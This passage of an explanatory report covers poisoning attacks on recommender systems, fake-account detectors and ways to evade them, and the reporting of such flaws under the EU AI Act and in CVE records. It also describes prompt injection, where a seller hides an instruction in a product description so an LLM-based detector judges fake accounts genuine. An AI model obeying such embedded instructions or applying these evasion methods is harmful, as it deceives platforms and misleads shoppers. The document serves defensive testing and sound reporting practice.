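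In the AGAS attack, one agent coordinates the rest. In each round, it gives every account one of four roles: exploring which items link the target to real users, promoting the target, rating ordinary popular items as camouflage, or doing nothing. The coordinator checks where the target appears in the lists the platform shows these accounts and whether the platform still accepts their ratings. If progress stalls or ratings disappear, the coordinator slows down, replaces suspicious accounts or changes strategy.

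The attacker never sees the recommender's parameters or the test users. After 18 rounds, Nguyen and colleagues trained each recommender from scratch twice, once on the clean data and once with all the fake interactions added. They used six public datasets and 11 recommenders. All 11 learn a list of numbers for each user and item, and some also pass information along a graph of who clicked what. The table gives HR@10 for unpopular targets on some of the recommenders that don't use a graph. MF is ordinary matrix factorisation, and GMF and NeuMF are neural versions of it.

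| Dataset | Recommender | No attack | Best earlier attack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | MF | 0.18% | 1.36% | 4.00% |
| MovieLens 1M | GMF | 0.09% | 0.88% | 2.26% |
| Netflix | NeuMF | 0.07% | 0.69% | 1.96% |
| Amazon | MF | 0.04% | 0.58% | 1.61% |
| MovieLens Tag Genome | GMF | 0.02% | 0.29% | 0.82% |

AGAS reached roughly three times the rate of the best earlier attack in each of these cases. Its lead was much smaller in a separate comparison where every attack used the same language model. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.15%, while the two earlier agent-based attacks reached 3.52% and 3.44%. The two comparisons may have used different settings, but the choice of language model could explain part of the gap in the table. AGAS still reached 2.24% with Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters.

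AGAS and IndirectAD can't be compared on how effective they are per fake account. Nguyen and colleagues gave every attack in a comparison the same number of fake users, but they don't state that number for their main results. In a separate experiment, they varied it from 0.5% to 3% of the user base. On MovieLens 1M, 0.5% is about 30 accounts, ten times as many as IndirectAD used.

AGAS took about 24 minutes to push a target into the top ten, but this was an offline experiment, where the recommender responds at once. If a shop retrains every night, 18 rounds with fresh feedback would take at least 18 days, and its fraud team would have that long to notice the attack.

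### What a rise in HR@10 leaves out

Suppose a tester attacks a copy of the shopping assistant's recommender. Of 10,000 real test users, 20 have the target in their top ten before the attack and 300 have it there afterwards, so HR@10 rises from 0.2% to 3%. The tester could truthfully report a fifteenfold increase, a gain of 2.8 percentage points, or 280 more users.

None of these figures indicates whether a seller could afford the attack. Suppose the shop has a million customers, the test users are a random sample of them, and a fake account with a believable history costs $3. The gain of 2.8 points then represents 28,000 more customers. If one in 200 of them buys the item and each sale earns the seller $20, the attack brings in $2,800. (All these numbers are invented.)

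| | 500 fake accounts | 10,000 fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 0.05% | 1% |
| HR@10 before and after | 0.2% and 3% | 0.2% and 3% |
| Cost of the accounts | $1,500 | $30,000 |
| Cost per extra customer reached | $0.05 | $1.07 |
| Result for the seller | Gain of $1,300 | Loss of $27,200 |

The same rise in HR@10 can earn or lose an attacker money, depending on how many accounts the fraud needs and what they cost. Readers can't tell which if a report leaves out those figures. The cost also depends on what the accounts have to do, since clicks are nearly free but orders are not.

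The target's starting popularity matters because the same gain can look very different. If 2,000 of the test users had already seen the item, 280 more would raise HR@10 from 20% to 22.8%, an increase of only 14%. If nobody had seen it, the relative increase would be infinite. Popularity also affects how well an attack works. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues on Books, with WRMF, random customers and the higher share of fake users, HR@20 changed as follows:

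| Popularity of the target | No attack | IndirectAD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of items | 0.67% | 0.97% | 0.30 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0% | 0.40% | 0.40 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 0% | 0.09% | 0.09 |
| Bottom half | 0% | 0.15% | 0.15 |

The main results for IndirectAD use targets from the second row, where the gain was largest. A seller whose item few people buy could expect a smaller gain.

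### Attacks on live services

Benchmarks leave out most of what a platform does to stop fraud, so results from live services are valuable. In 2017, Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, reported attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". Such lists depend on co-visits, which occur when the same visitor views two items. In the version that Amazon had published, the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is

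$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{w_i w_j}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of co-visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the total visits to each item.

This formula favours unpopular items. Suppose shoe A has 1,000 views, shoe B has 4,000, and they share 100 co-visits. Their similarity is 0.05. An attacker's shoe, C, has ten views and no co-visits. Ten fake co-visits with A raise C's similarity to A to $10/\sqrt{1010\times 20}\approx 0.07$, which puts C above B in A's list. If C had started with 10,000 views, it would have needed about 160 fake co-visits to overtake B. YouTube reduced this weakness by excluding videos with very few views.

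Yang and Gong faked co-visits with a script that opened pairs of pages one after the other from a single computer. They used a service that cost about $10 a month to change the computer's apparent location. On YouTube, they generated at most about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours for three weeks. By the end, each of their 20 promoted videos appeared beside more than 200 other videos on average. Those other videos had more than 600,000 views in total, but this includes views from before the attack, so it doesn't measure how many people saw the promoted video.

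The other services were harder to manipulate. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so Yang and Gong had to register ten accounts by hand. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared beside just over 20 others. The researchers did not attack lists based on purchases because buying the items would have cost too much. They kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies.

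These results are good evidence that fake behaviour could change real recommendations in 2017, but poor evidence about the same services in 2026, because the companies have had nine years to change their recommenders and fraud checks. Newer attacks on live recommenders are hard to find in the published research, partly because such experiments affect people who never agreed to take part. Mao and colleagues say that their benchmark results don't show how IndirectAD would perform against a commercial platform's defences.

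There is newer evidence that a short burst of unusual behaviour can affect a live recommender after the burst ends. In a large randomised experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. The campaign changed what users clicked on, the recommender learned from those clicks, and users' feeds and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. This supports the second half of the attack, in which the recommender keeps applying what it has learned. It doesn't show that fake accounts would get past a filter, because the users' behaviour was genuine.

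### How well filters find fake accounts

A filter has to catch fake accounts without removing too many real customers, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) reports both rates for six detectors. It tests them against six attacks on film (MovieLens 1M), news and Amazon clothing data, with one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. The table gives the averages over the six attacks, with the detection rate first and the false-alarm rate second.

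| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| GAGE | 40% / 24.9% | 83% / 5.3% | 89% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | 59% / 10.1% | 81% / 17.1% | 65% / 7.7% |
| Catch the Black Sheep | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.1% | 99% / 0.2% | 100% / 0.5% |

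The last two detectors start with a low-compute filter that flags accounts that closely resemble another account or click on an unusual number of unpopular items. A language model then classifies each flagged account by whether a real person would have chosen the items in its history, based on their titles and descriptions. SemanticShield uses a small language model that Li and colleagues trained for the task.

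As with TrojAI's scanners, even a low false-alarm rate matters when real cases are rare. Suppose a shop has 10,000 genuine customers and 100 fake accounts, and the detection rates are those for clothing. SemanticShield would flag nearly all the fake accounts and 51 customers, so a third of the flagged accounts would be genuine. Catch the Black Sheep would flag 77 fake accounts and 177 customers. If the attacker needed only ten accounts, as IndirectAD did on Books, SemanticShield would still flag 51 customers but at most ten fake accounts. The shop could reasonably ignore flagged accounts' clicks in training, but closing those accounts would punish many genuine customers.

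The shop can't rely on ordinary quality figures instead. On MovieLens, the share of users whose top 50 contained a film they had actually chosen fell from 34.65% to 34.34% under the attacks. A change that small would hardly stand out from normal variation.

Several research groups have used the detector Catch the Black Sheep, which makes it possible to compare older and newer attacks. It starts with a few suspicious actions and then treats the users and items connected to them as suspicious too. In tests by Li and colleagues, it caught 77% to 95% of the fake accounts. *AlignPoison* (2026) presents an attack on generative recommenders, which produce a recommendation piece by piece, as a language model produces text. When set to flag 1% of genuine users, the detector caught 0.0% to 1.2% of the fake users in this attack, about as many as random flagging would catch.

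The detector's AUC against IndirectAD was never above 0.22, which Mao and colleagues describe as extremely low. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector usually ranked the fake accounts as less suspicious than real customers. Its scores therefore did distinguish the two groups, and reversing the ranking would give an AUC of at least 0.78. A defender would have to know in advance to reverse it, which a shop could learn by planting its own fake accounts in the test copy.

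The AGAS results have the same peculiarity. On MovieLens 100K, the detector BaseDetect caught 92% of the accounts from an older attack, PoisonRec, but only 34.5% of those from AGAS. Nguyen and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, but their other scores allow an estimate. Only 36% of the accounts the detector flagged were fake, and it classified 38.5% of all accounts correctly. If these scores describe the same set of users, about half of the accounts in the test were fake and the detector flagged about 58% of the genuine ones. No shop would use a filter with so many false alarms, so the low detection rate doesn't show how AGAS would do against a filter with an acceptable number of them.

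### Attackers who know the filter

According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), two attacks, RecUP and GSA-GANs, use leading detectors to check whether their fake users would escape detection. Other attacks train a second network to tell fake profiles from real ones, then improve the fake profiles until the network can no longer distinguish them.

Mao and colleagues ran a simple test of this with IndirectAD, which can be detected because every fake account has both the bridge item and the target in its history. A detector that looks for unusual pairs of items reached an AUC of 0.72 against it. When only 30% of the fake accounts contained both items, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the attack also lost almost half of its effect, with HR@20 falling from 0.74% to 0.40%. A defence can therefore be useful even if it doesn't catch every account, because avoiding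 it weakens the attack.

SemanticShield has not been tested against an attack of this kind. Li and colleagues tested it on two attacks that were absent from its training, and it caught at least 96.7% of the fake accounts, but neither attack was designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew the method could keep each account just below both thresholds of the first filter. That filter treats every account it passes as genuine, so the language model would never read the account's history. Sellers also write the titles and descriptions that the language model reads, so a seller could use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a description that tells the model to judge the account genuine.

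Attackers can also imitate the extra information that filters use to detect fake profiles. Wang and Du point out that fake profiles with only ratings are easier to detect if the recommender also uses attributes such as age or occupation, so their attack copies these attributes from real users and generates ratings to match. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds written reviews that give plausible reasons for the fake ratings.

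### Changing the item instead of the customers

A seller may not need fake accounts if the recommender also uses pictures and text. The seller can alter the item's photo or description so that the trained recommender scores it higher. This is evasion, because the model itself stays the same. If $\phi$ is the recommender's fixed parameters, $U$ the set of test users and $x$ the content of the target item $t$, the attacker looks for

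$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbf{1}\left[t \in \text{TopK}(u;\phi,x')\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the target is in the user's top $K$ and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is HR@K. The set $\mathcal{S}(x)$ contains the allowed changes, for instance those that alter each pixel by no more than a set amount. The search involves no retraining.

One altered photo has to appeal to customers with different tastes. Suppose a recommender rates how sporty and how elegant a shoe looks in its photo, and both ratings are 0.5. For 700 customers, the shoe's score is 0.9 times the sporty rating plus 0.1 times the elegant rating. For the other 300, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The shoe therefore scores 0.5 for everyone, but it needs 0.65 to enter the top ten. Suppose also that the attacker can alter the photo enough to add a total of 0.2 to the two ratings. Adding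 it all to the sporty rating raises the score to 0.68 for the 700 customers and 0.54 for the 300, so only the 700 see the shoe. Adding it all to the elegant rating gives 0.52 and 0.66, so only the 300 see it. Splitting it equally gives 0.6 for everyone, which is too low for any customer to see the shoe.

Small pixel changes work better in a listing photo than in a printed pattern, because the seller uploads the file directly. The shop may still resize or compress the photo, so the tester should put the altered version through the same processing.

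The two attacks need different tests:

| | Fake accounts | Altered item content |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Clicks, orders and ratings | The picture or text of their own item |
| Recommender during the test | Retrained from scratch | Unchanged |
| Recommenders at risk | Any that learn from customers' behaviour | Only those that use pictures or text |
| Budget to report | Accounts, interactions, money and time | Size of the change and number of edits |
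| Comparison | Retraining without the fake accounts | The original item, and a random change of the same size |

IndirectAD and AGAS don't alter the items, so their success rates can't be used to predict how well altered content would work. Among the cases in this series, the closest evidence comes from the attacks on web agents in which a seller changed the photo in their own listing. Those attacks misled a model reading a page rather than a recommender ranking a catalogue, so they give no HR@K figures.

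Attacks on text are harder to define than attacks on pictures because sellers are allowed to improve their descriptions. The shop has to decide beforehand which changes count as an attack. It could, for example, permit any true statement about the shoe and forbid false brand names and text that customers cannot see.

A test that holds the model fixed can also underestimate the damage. If the altered photo puts the shoe in front of more people, some of them will click on it, and those genuine clicks become training data. The shoe may then keep its higher rank even after the shop restores the original photo. A tester could check this by simulating the extra clicks, retraining the model, and measuring HR@K again with the original photo.

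### When the assistant passes on the ranking

The IndirectAD and AGAS experiments stopped at the ranked list and included no assistant to relay it to customers, so they did not measure how often an assistant would present a manipulated ranking as its own advice.

There is some reason to expect that it often would. In the web-agent study, GPT-4o could check a false caption against a screenshot, but the assistant has no similar check for a poisoned ranking, because every shoe in it is real and only the order is wrong. The assistant might even add a reason, such as the shoe's popularity with runners, when that popularity came from fake accounts. If the attacker has also posted generated reviews and the assistant reads them, the same campaign influences both the ranking and the explanation.

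The end-to-end rate could also be lower than HR@10. In the constructed example, 300 of 10,000 test users had the target in their top ten. If the assistant mentioned only three items and named the target to 80 of those users, the end-to-end rate would be 0.8%, compared with 3% for the recommender. If the assistant instead read all ten items and preferred the one with the most enthusiastic reviews, the rate could be close to 3%.

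The shop can measure this with the two recommenders it has already trained in the test copy. The tester sends the same 10,000 requests through the assistant twice, once with the clean ranking and once with the poisoned one, and counts the replies that name the target shoe. The tester should also record whether each of those replies recommends the shoe or only lists it, since customers may trust a recommendation more. Checking whether they do would require a study comparing what people choose from a plain list with what they choose after the assistant's advice.

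## Reporting the results: the EU AI Act and vulnerability records

People who took no part in a test, such as managers, customers or, for some systems, regulators, have to decide what to do about the result. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep records of such tests for certain AI systems, and the software industry has its own way of publishing security flaws. Neither requires all the information a reader needs to interpret an attack success rate.

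### Article 15 and the technical documentation

The AI Act became law in 2024 and places some of its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of all three throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 5 requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate:

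- the training data (data poisoning);
- pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning);
- the inputs, to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion).

The paragraph also covers confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It sets no success rate, perturbation limit or number of trials.

The wording may not cover every attack in the shopping-assistant example. A downloaded detector is clearly a pre-trained component used in training if the company trains it further, but it fits that description less well if the company uses it as delivered. The paragraph also refers to "unauthorised third parties". That fits a seller who breaks the shop's rules by using fake accounts, but it may not fit a manufacturer that prints a pattern on its own shoe, because the manufacturer needs nobody's permission to do so.

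The law and the research also use "robustness" differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) explains that researchers use the word for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an attacker caused them. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults under robustness, in paragraph 4, and attacks under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. A company should therefore file an adversarial robustness test as evidence of cybersecurity. The paper also finds shortcomings in these provisions and recommends that future standards connect the legal terms with the research.

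Paragraph 4 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This can happen when a recommender learns from users' clicks on the lists it produced.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market, and Annex IV lists the contents. As adopted in 2024, the annex includes:

- pre-trained systems and tools from other suppliers, and how the provider used or changed them;
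- the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data;
- the test procedures, the test data, and the metrics for accuracy and robustness;
- test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible;
- the cybersecurity measures.

Authorities can demand this documentation, but the provider does not have to publish it. Customers receive instructions for use, which under Article 13 must include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

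Annex IV does not mention an attacker profile or an attack success rate, so a provider could file a signed report that leaves both out. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests, so a provider could answer "yes" even if the tests were weak.

### Which detectors and recommenders the Act covers

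Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on the type of model. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a product that already needs outside approval under EU safety law, or because its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that marks tumours, in a medical device that needs third-party approval | Yes | Regulated product |
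| Camera system that identifies people at a distance by their faces | Yes, where the use is legal | Biometric identification is on the list |
| Recommender that targets job advertisements | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| Traffic-sign recognition in a car | Not directly | Vehicle-approval law applies instead, and future rules under it must take the Act's requirements into account |
| Recommender on a social media platform | Generally no | The European Parliament proposed including the largest platforms in 2023, but the final list omits them |
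| Detector and recommender in the shopping assistant | No | No listed use and no safety function |

The Act exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a job recommender that builds profiles of its users remains high-risk.

The shop's position under the Act could also change if the assistant began to assess customers' creditworthiness before offering payment by instalments. That part of the assistant would be high-risk, even though the detector and recommender had not changed.

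### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

One reason for the delay was the lack of European standards. The Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Their work includes a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This presumption begins only when the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal,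 so a provider should check there before relying on one. Without this presumption, the provider has to justify its own choice of attacks, limits and acceptable failure rates.

### A weakness in an email classifier, filed as a software flaw

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each published software flaw a number so that security teams can track it. In March 2020 it published a record about a trained model that scored emails for Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter. The filter wrote the scores into the emails' headers. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the model and learn to write malicious emails that scored well. The copy is called a surrogate, and using those emails against the real filter is called a transfer attack.

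Accounts of the damage differ. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes researchers who bypassed the live system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says the copied score was an interim value the product did not use directly to block spam. It adds that most customers also ran a newer engine that updated in real time, and that the company changed its spam rules every five minutes. An end-to-end success rate could have helped settle the dispute, but a CVE record has no standard field for one.

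The format suited the case in some ways. The record named a product and gave customers a number to search for, and Proofpoint could tell them how to close the leak without changing the model. The company advised them to reject mail to non-existent recipients, because bounce messages could reveal the headers, and offered the option of removing the scores.

The version fields worked less well. The description gives a date instead of a version number, covering the product "through 2019-09-08", and the product and version fields contain only "n/a". Proofpoint lists every version as affected. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Comparison", although a separate category, CWE-1039, exists for recognition systems that mishandle adversarial inputs. A search for CWE-1039 would probably miss the case.

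The severity score shows another mismatch. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, version 3.1 uses

$$\text{score} = 6.42\left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right] + 8.22\,V X P U$$

and rounds the result up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10 and a score of 0 if there is no impact. $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. $V$, $X$, $P$ and $U$ describe how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw.

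For the Proofpoint flaw, ease of attack contributes 2.22 and a low effect on confidentiality contributes 1.41, so the score is 3.7, or "Low". The record rates the effect on integrity as "none", although it describes the attacker's goal as delivering malicious emails. A low effect on integrity would have raised the score to 4.8 and a high one to 6.5, both "Medium". The published score therefore covers the copying of the model but not the evasion that the copy makes possible. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 4.3, or "Medium", under the older version 2.0.

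### How severity scoring stands now

Scoring the general weakness is harder still. In March 2020 CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, warned in a published note that attackers can force arbitrary errors from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method. CERT/CC named no vendor and assigned no severity. It recommended adversarial training and ordinary layers of protection but knew of no specific practical solution.

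In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) tried to score this weakness with CVSS and arrived at 10.0, the maximum, because CVSS scores assume the reasonable worst case and the misled model could be steering a car. They suspected that the problem was with CVSS.

Spring and colleagues also imagined a CVE record for a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two public object detectors. A record about specific detectors could give specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, because a pattern that also works in infrared is harder to make. But both detectors have many copies and derivatives, and nobody has a list of the products that contain them. They add that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have an open record. Many organisations must fix known flaws promptly, but these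 flaws would have no patch.

The format works better when a company ships the model inside software with version numbers. In 2025 Microsoft published a record of a flaw in Windows Hello, its biometric sign-in system, that could let an attacker impersonate a user with adversarial inputs. The record lists the affected Windows versions and the build that fixes each one. It scores the flaw 5.1 and rates the effect on integrity as high, which suits an evasion attack better than the "none" in Proofpoint's record. GCVE's public listing *CWE-1039* had only six records in this category in July 2026. They include a chatbot flaw that exposed other users' credentials and a Cisco flaw involving crafted file-transfer traffic, so fewer than six are evasion cases.

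Newer scoring systems focus on agents. On 19 March, Huang (2026) announced a version for agentic AI in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to *AI Security*, a page by the security company Spektion, the method starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for what the agent can do, the current threat and the protections in place. Spektion calls the system early-stage and says CVSS is still the main way to rate a CVE. If the initial CVSS score ignores evasion, as Proofpoint's does, the adjustments start from an inaccurate score.

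### A vendor report that leads with 72%

Commercial test reports also show this problem with single numbers. AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), from a business within the Bosch group, covers evasion attacks on an image classifier. Its summary gives a maximum "adversarial efficacy" of 72.0%, warns of financial, legal and reputational consequences, and recommends AIShield's own defence product. The table compares the information a reader needs with what the report's text provides.

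| What a reader needs | What the text provides |
|---|---|
| Model attacked | An "extracted model", apparently a copy of the original |
| Definition of success | None for "efficacy" |
| Perturbation limit | An epsilon of 0.5, without a unit or a type of measure |
| Attack and settings | A list of more than 30 methods, not linked to the results |
| Number of images | 6,000 in other tables, none given for the 72% |
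| Clean performance | 99.0% accuracy for the original model |
| Attacker's budget | None |
| Effect on the application | General warnings, with no description of what the classifier is for |

The limit on the perturbation, epsilon, matters most here. Efficacy was 2% at an epsilon of 0.05, 44% at 0.3 and 72% at 0.5. If epsilon is the largest change to a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. No classifier could recognise that, so a strong attack should have succeeded much more than 72% of the time, unless there were very few classes. At 8/255, a common limit for colour photos, efficacy would presumably have been no higher than 2%. If epsilon instead limits $\|\delta\|_2$, 0.5 is a small change and 72% is a serious result. The side-by-side pictures of original and altered images may help a reader judge, but epsilon still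 needs to be defined.

Another table gives the copy's accuracy on 6,000 adversarial samples as 0.52%, so over 99% of them fooled it. That doesn't match the 72% figure unless the samples came from different attacks or AIShield had already removed the samples that failed. The table's rows for mixtures of original and adversarial images add almost no information because they are very close to weighted averages of the all-original and all-adversarial results.

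The list of methods includes DPatch and ShapeShifter, which are attacks on object detectors, so it is probably a standard list of what the tool can do rather than a record of what AIShield ran on this classifier.

All six efficacy figures are whole percentages, which could mean that the test used 100 images. If so, the 95% range around 72% is about 62% to 80%. With 6,000 images, it would be 71% to 73%.

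The report usefully includes a date, a job number and a checksum that readers can use to detect later changes, and it shows how the result depends on epsilon. Its main omission is the success rate of the same images on the original model, which is the model an attacker would face.

### A specimen report for the shopping assistant

The following report covers the imitation-shoe attack, with the scope set earlier under the OWASP procedure. Everything in it is invented. The ranges are 95% intervals from the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

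| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Detector 4.2 with file hash; confidence threshold 0.5; app 9.1; language model and prompt as of 7 September 2026; photos resized to 640 by 640 pixels |
| Dates | 7 to 25 September 2026 |
| Attacker profile | Maker of an imitation shoe who wants the label "Brand A"; sees labels but no scores; has a public detector and catalogue photos; one engineer, 15 working days, $5,000 and 20,000 photos |
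| Perturbation limit | Printed pattern on at most 20% of the shoe's side, without Brand A's name or logo |
| Attacks and settings | Three patterns designed by hand; six from PGD on a surrogate (500 steps of 0.01, 50 simulated views, three restarts); three from a black-box search (342 candidates, 50 views each) |
| Clean performance | On 2,000 ordinary photos, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.91 for Brand A and 0.87 for the imitation's own class; mAP@50 was 0.84 |
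| Test photos | 200 per pattern: 40 people took five each |
| Controls | Plain shoe: detector wrong in 6 of 200 photos, assistant in 4; plain dark panel: 5 and 3 |
| Component ASR | Pattern 7: 46 of 200, or 23% (18% to 29%); all 12 patterns: 214 of 2,400, or 8.9% |
| End-to-end ASR | Pattern 7: 31 of 200, or 15.5% (11% to 21%); all 12 patterns: 131 of 2,400, or 5.5% |
| Confirmation | Pattern 7 on 200 new photos: assistant wrong in 27 |
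| Result and severity | Fail, because the limit was fewer than 20 in 200; customers could buy an imitation as Brand A; no physical danger |
| Untested paths | White-box search, backdoors, fake accounts, hidden text in product descriptions, live camera view, dirty shoes, other brands |
| Retest when | The detector, threshold, language model, prompt or photo processing changes; the detector moves to phones; a closer public surrogate appears; or six months pass |

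All 31 wrong replies followed a wrong label from the detector. The detector made 46 such mistakes, so the language model corrected the other 15. Changing the language model triggers a retest because a different one might not correct them.

Pattern 7 was the best of 12, and the highest of several measured rates tends to be partly luck, so the tester needs a confirmation run on new photos for a fair estimate. The interval may also be too narrow, since five photos by the same person are likely to resemble one another.

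OWASP AI Exchange asks testers of AI agents to report untested threat categories and treats gaps in coverage as findings. The same rule is useful here because, without the row on untested paths, a manager could think a later pass cleared the whole assistant, even though nobody had tested the recommender.

The severity row describes the consequences in words because a CVSS score would depend on debatable choices. One assessor could classify the attack as physical, since somebody has to print a shoe, and rate its effect on integrity as low. Another could classify it as a network attack, since the photo arrives over the internet, and rate the effect as high. If both consider the attack complex and dependent on a customer's action, their CVSS 3.1 scores would be 1.8 and 5.3.

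### Fifty trials without a success

Suppose the tester also photographs pattern 7 in dim light 50 times and the assistant never says "Brand A". The earlier calculation for 200 photos without a wrong label, repeated for 50, gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate $p$:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 5.8%, or 58 wrong answers per 1,000 photos. One success in the 50 trials would have raised this upper bound to about 9.1%.

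Whether 50 trials are enough depends on the shop's limit. They rule out a success rate of 10%, the threshold in the specimen, under those lighting conditions. Ruling out 1% would take 299 trials without a success.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 50 photos come from five sessions with ten nearly identical photos each, the tester may have only five independent trials, and the bound rises to about 45%. A report should therefore state the number of photos and how many people, shoes and sessions they came from.

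### How much of an attack to publish

Security researchers usually warn a company before they publish a flaw, so that it can prepare a fix. Spring and colleagues found that researchers who attack trained models tend to publish without warning, and predicted a conflict if CVE numbers brought the two groups together. Advance warning is also harder to apply to detectors because it assumes that a fix will arrive, and a retrained detector may stop the reported pattern but still fail against the next one.

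Publishing an attack in detail lets other testers repeat it, which is impossible for the unnamed cars in the traffic-sign study, and lets developers check whether a new defence stops it. Secrecy also offers limited protection. CERT/CC warns that defences that preprocess the input or obscure the gradient fail once an attacker knows about them.

However, some details help an attacker much more than others. Anyone with the image file of pattern 7 can skip the search and print the pattern, saving up to 15 working days and $5,000. The number of photos, the size of the pattern and the name of the method, which AIShield's readers lack, would save an attacker very little because PGD and the detector are already public.

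The shop should therefore give everything, including the patterns and the surrogate, to its developers and any independent auditor, but publish the specimen report without those files. A provider of a high-risk system would also put the full test logs in its technical documentation, which the authorities can inspect. The shop could release the files to other researchers once a retrained detector has passed the same test.

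Other shops may have built their detectors from the same public model, and pattern 7 might work against those detectors too. The shop should warn the model's publisher before releasing even the summary, though the publisher may not know who has downloaded the model. If imitation shoes with a similar pattern are already on sale, withholding the file protects almost nobody, and a prompt warning to other shops is more useful.
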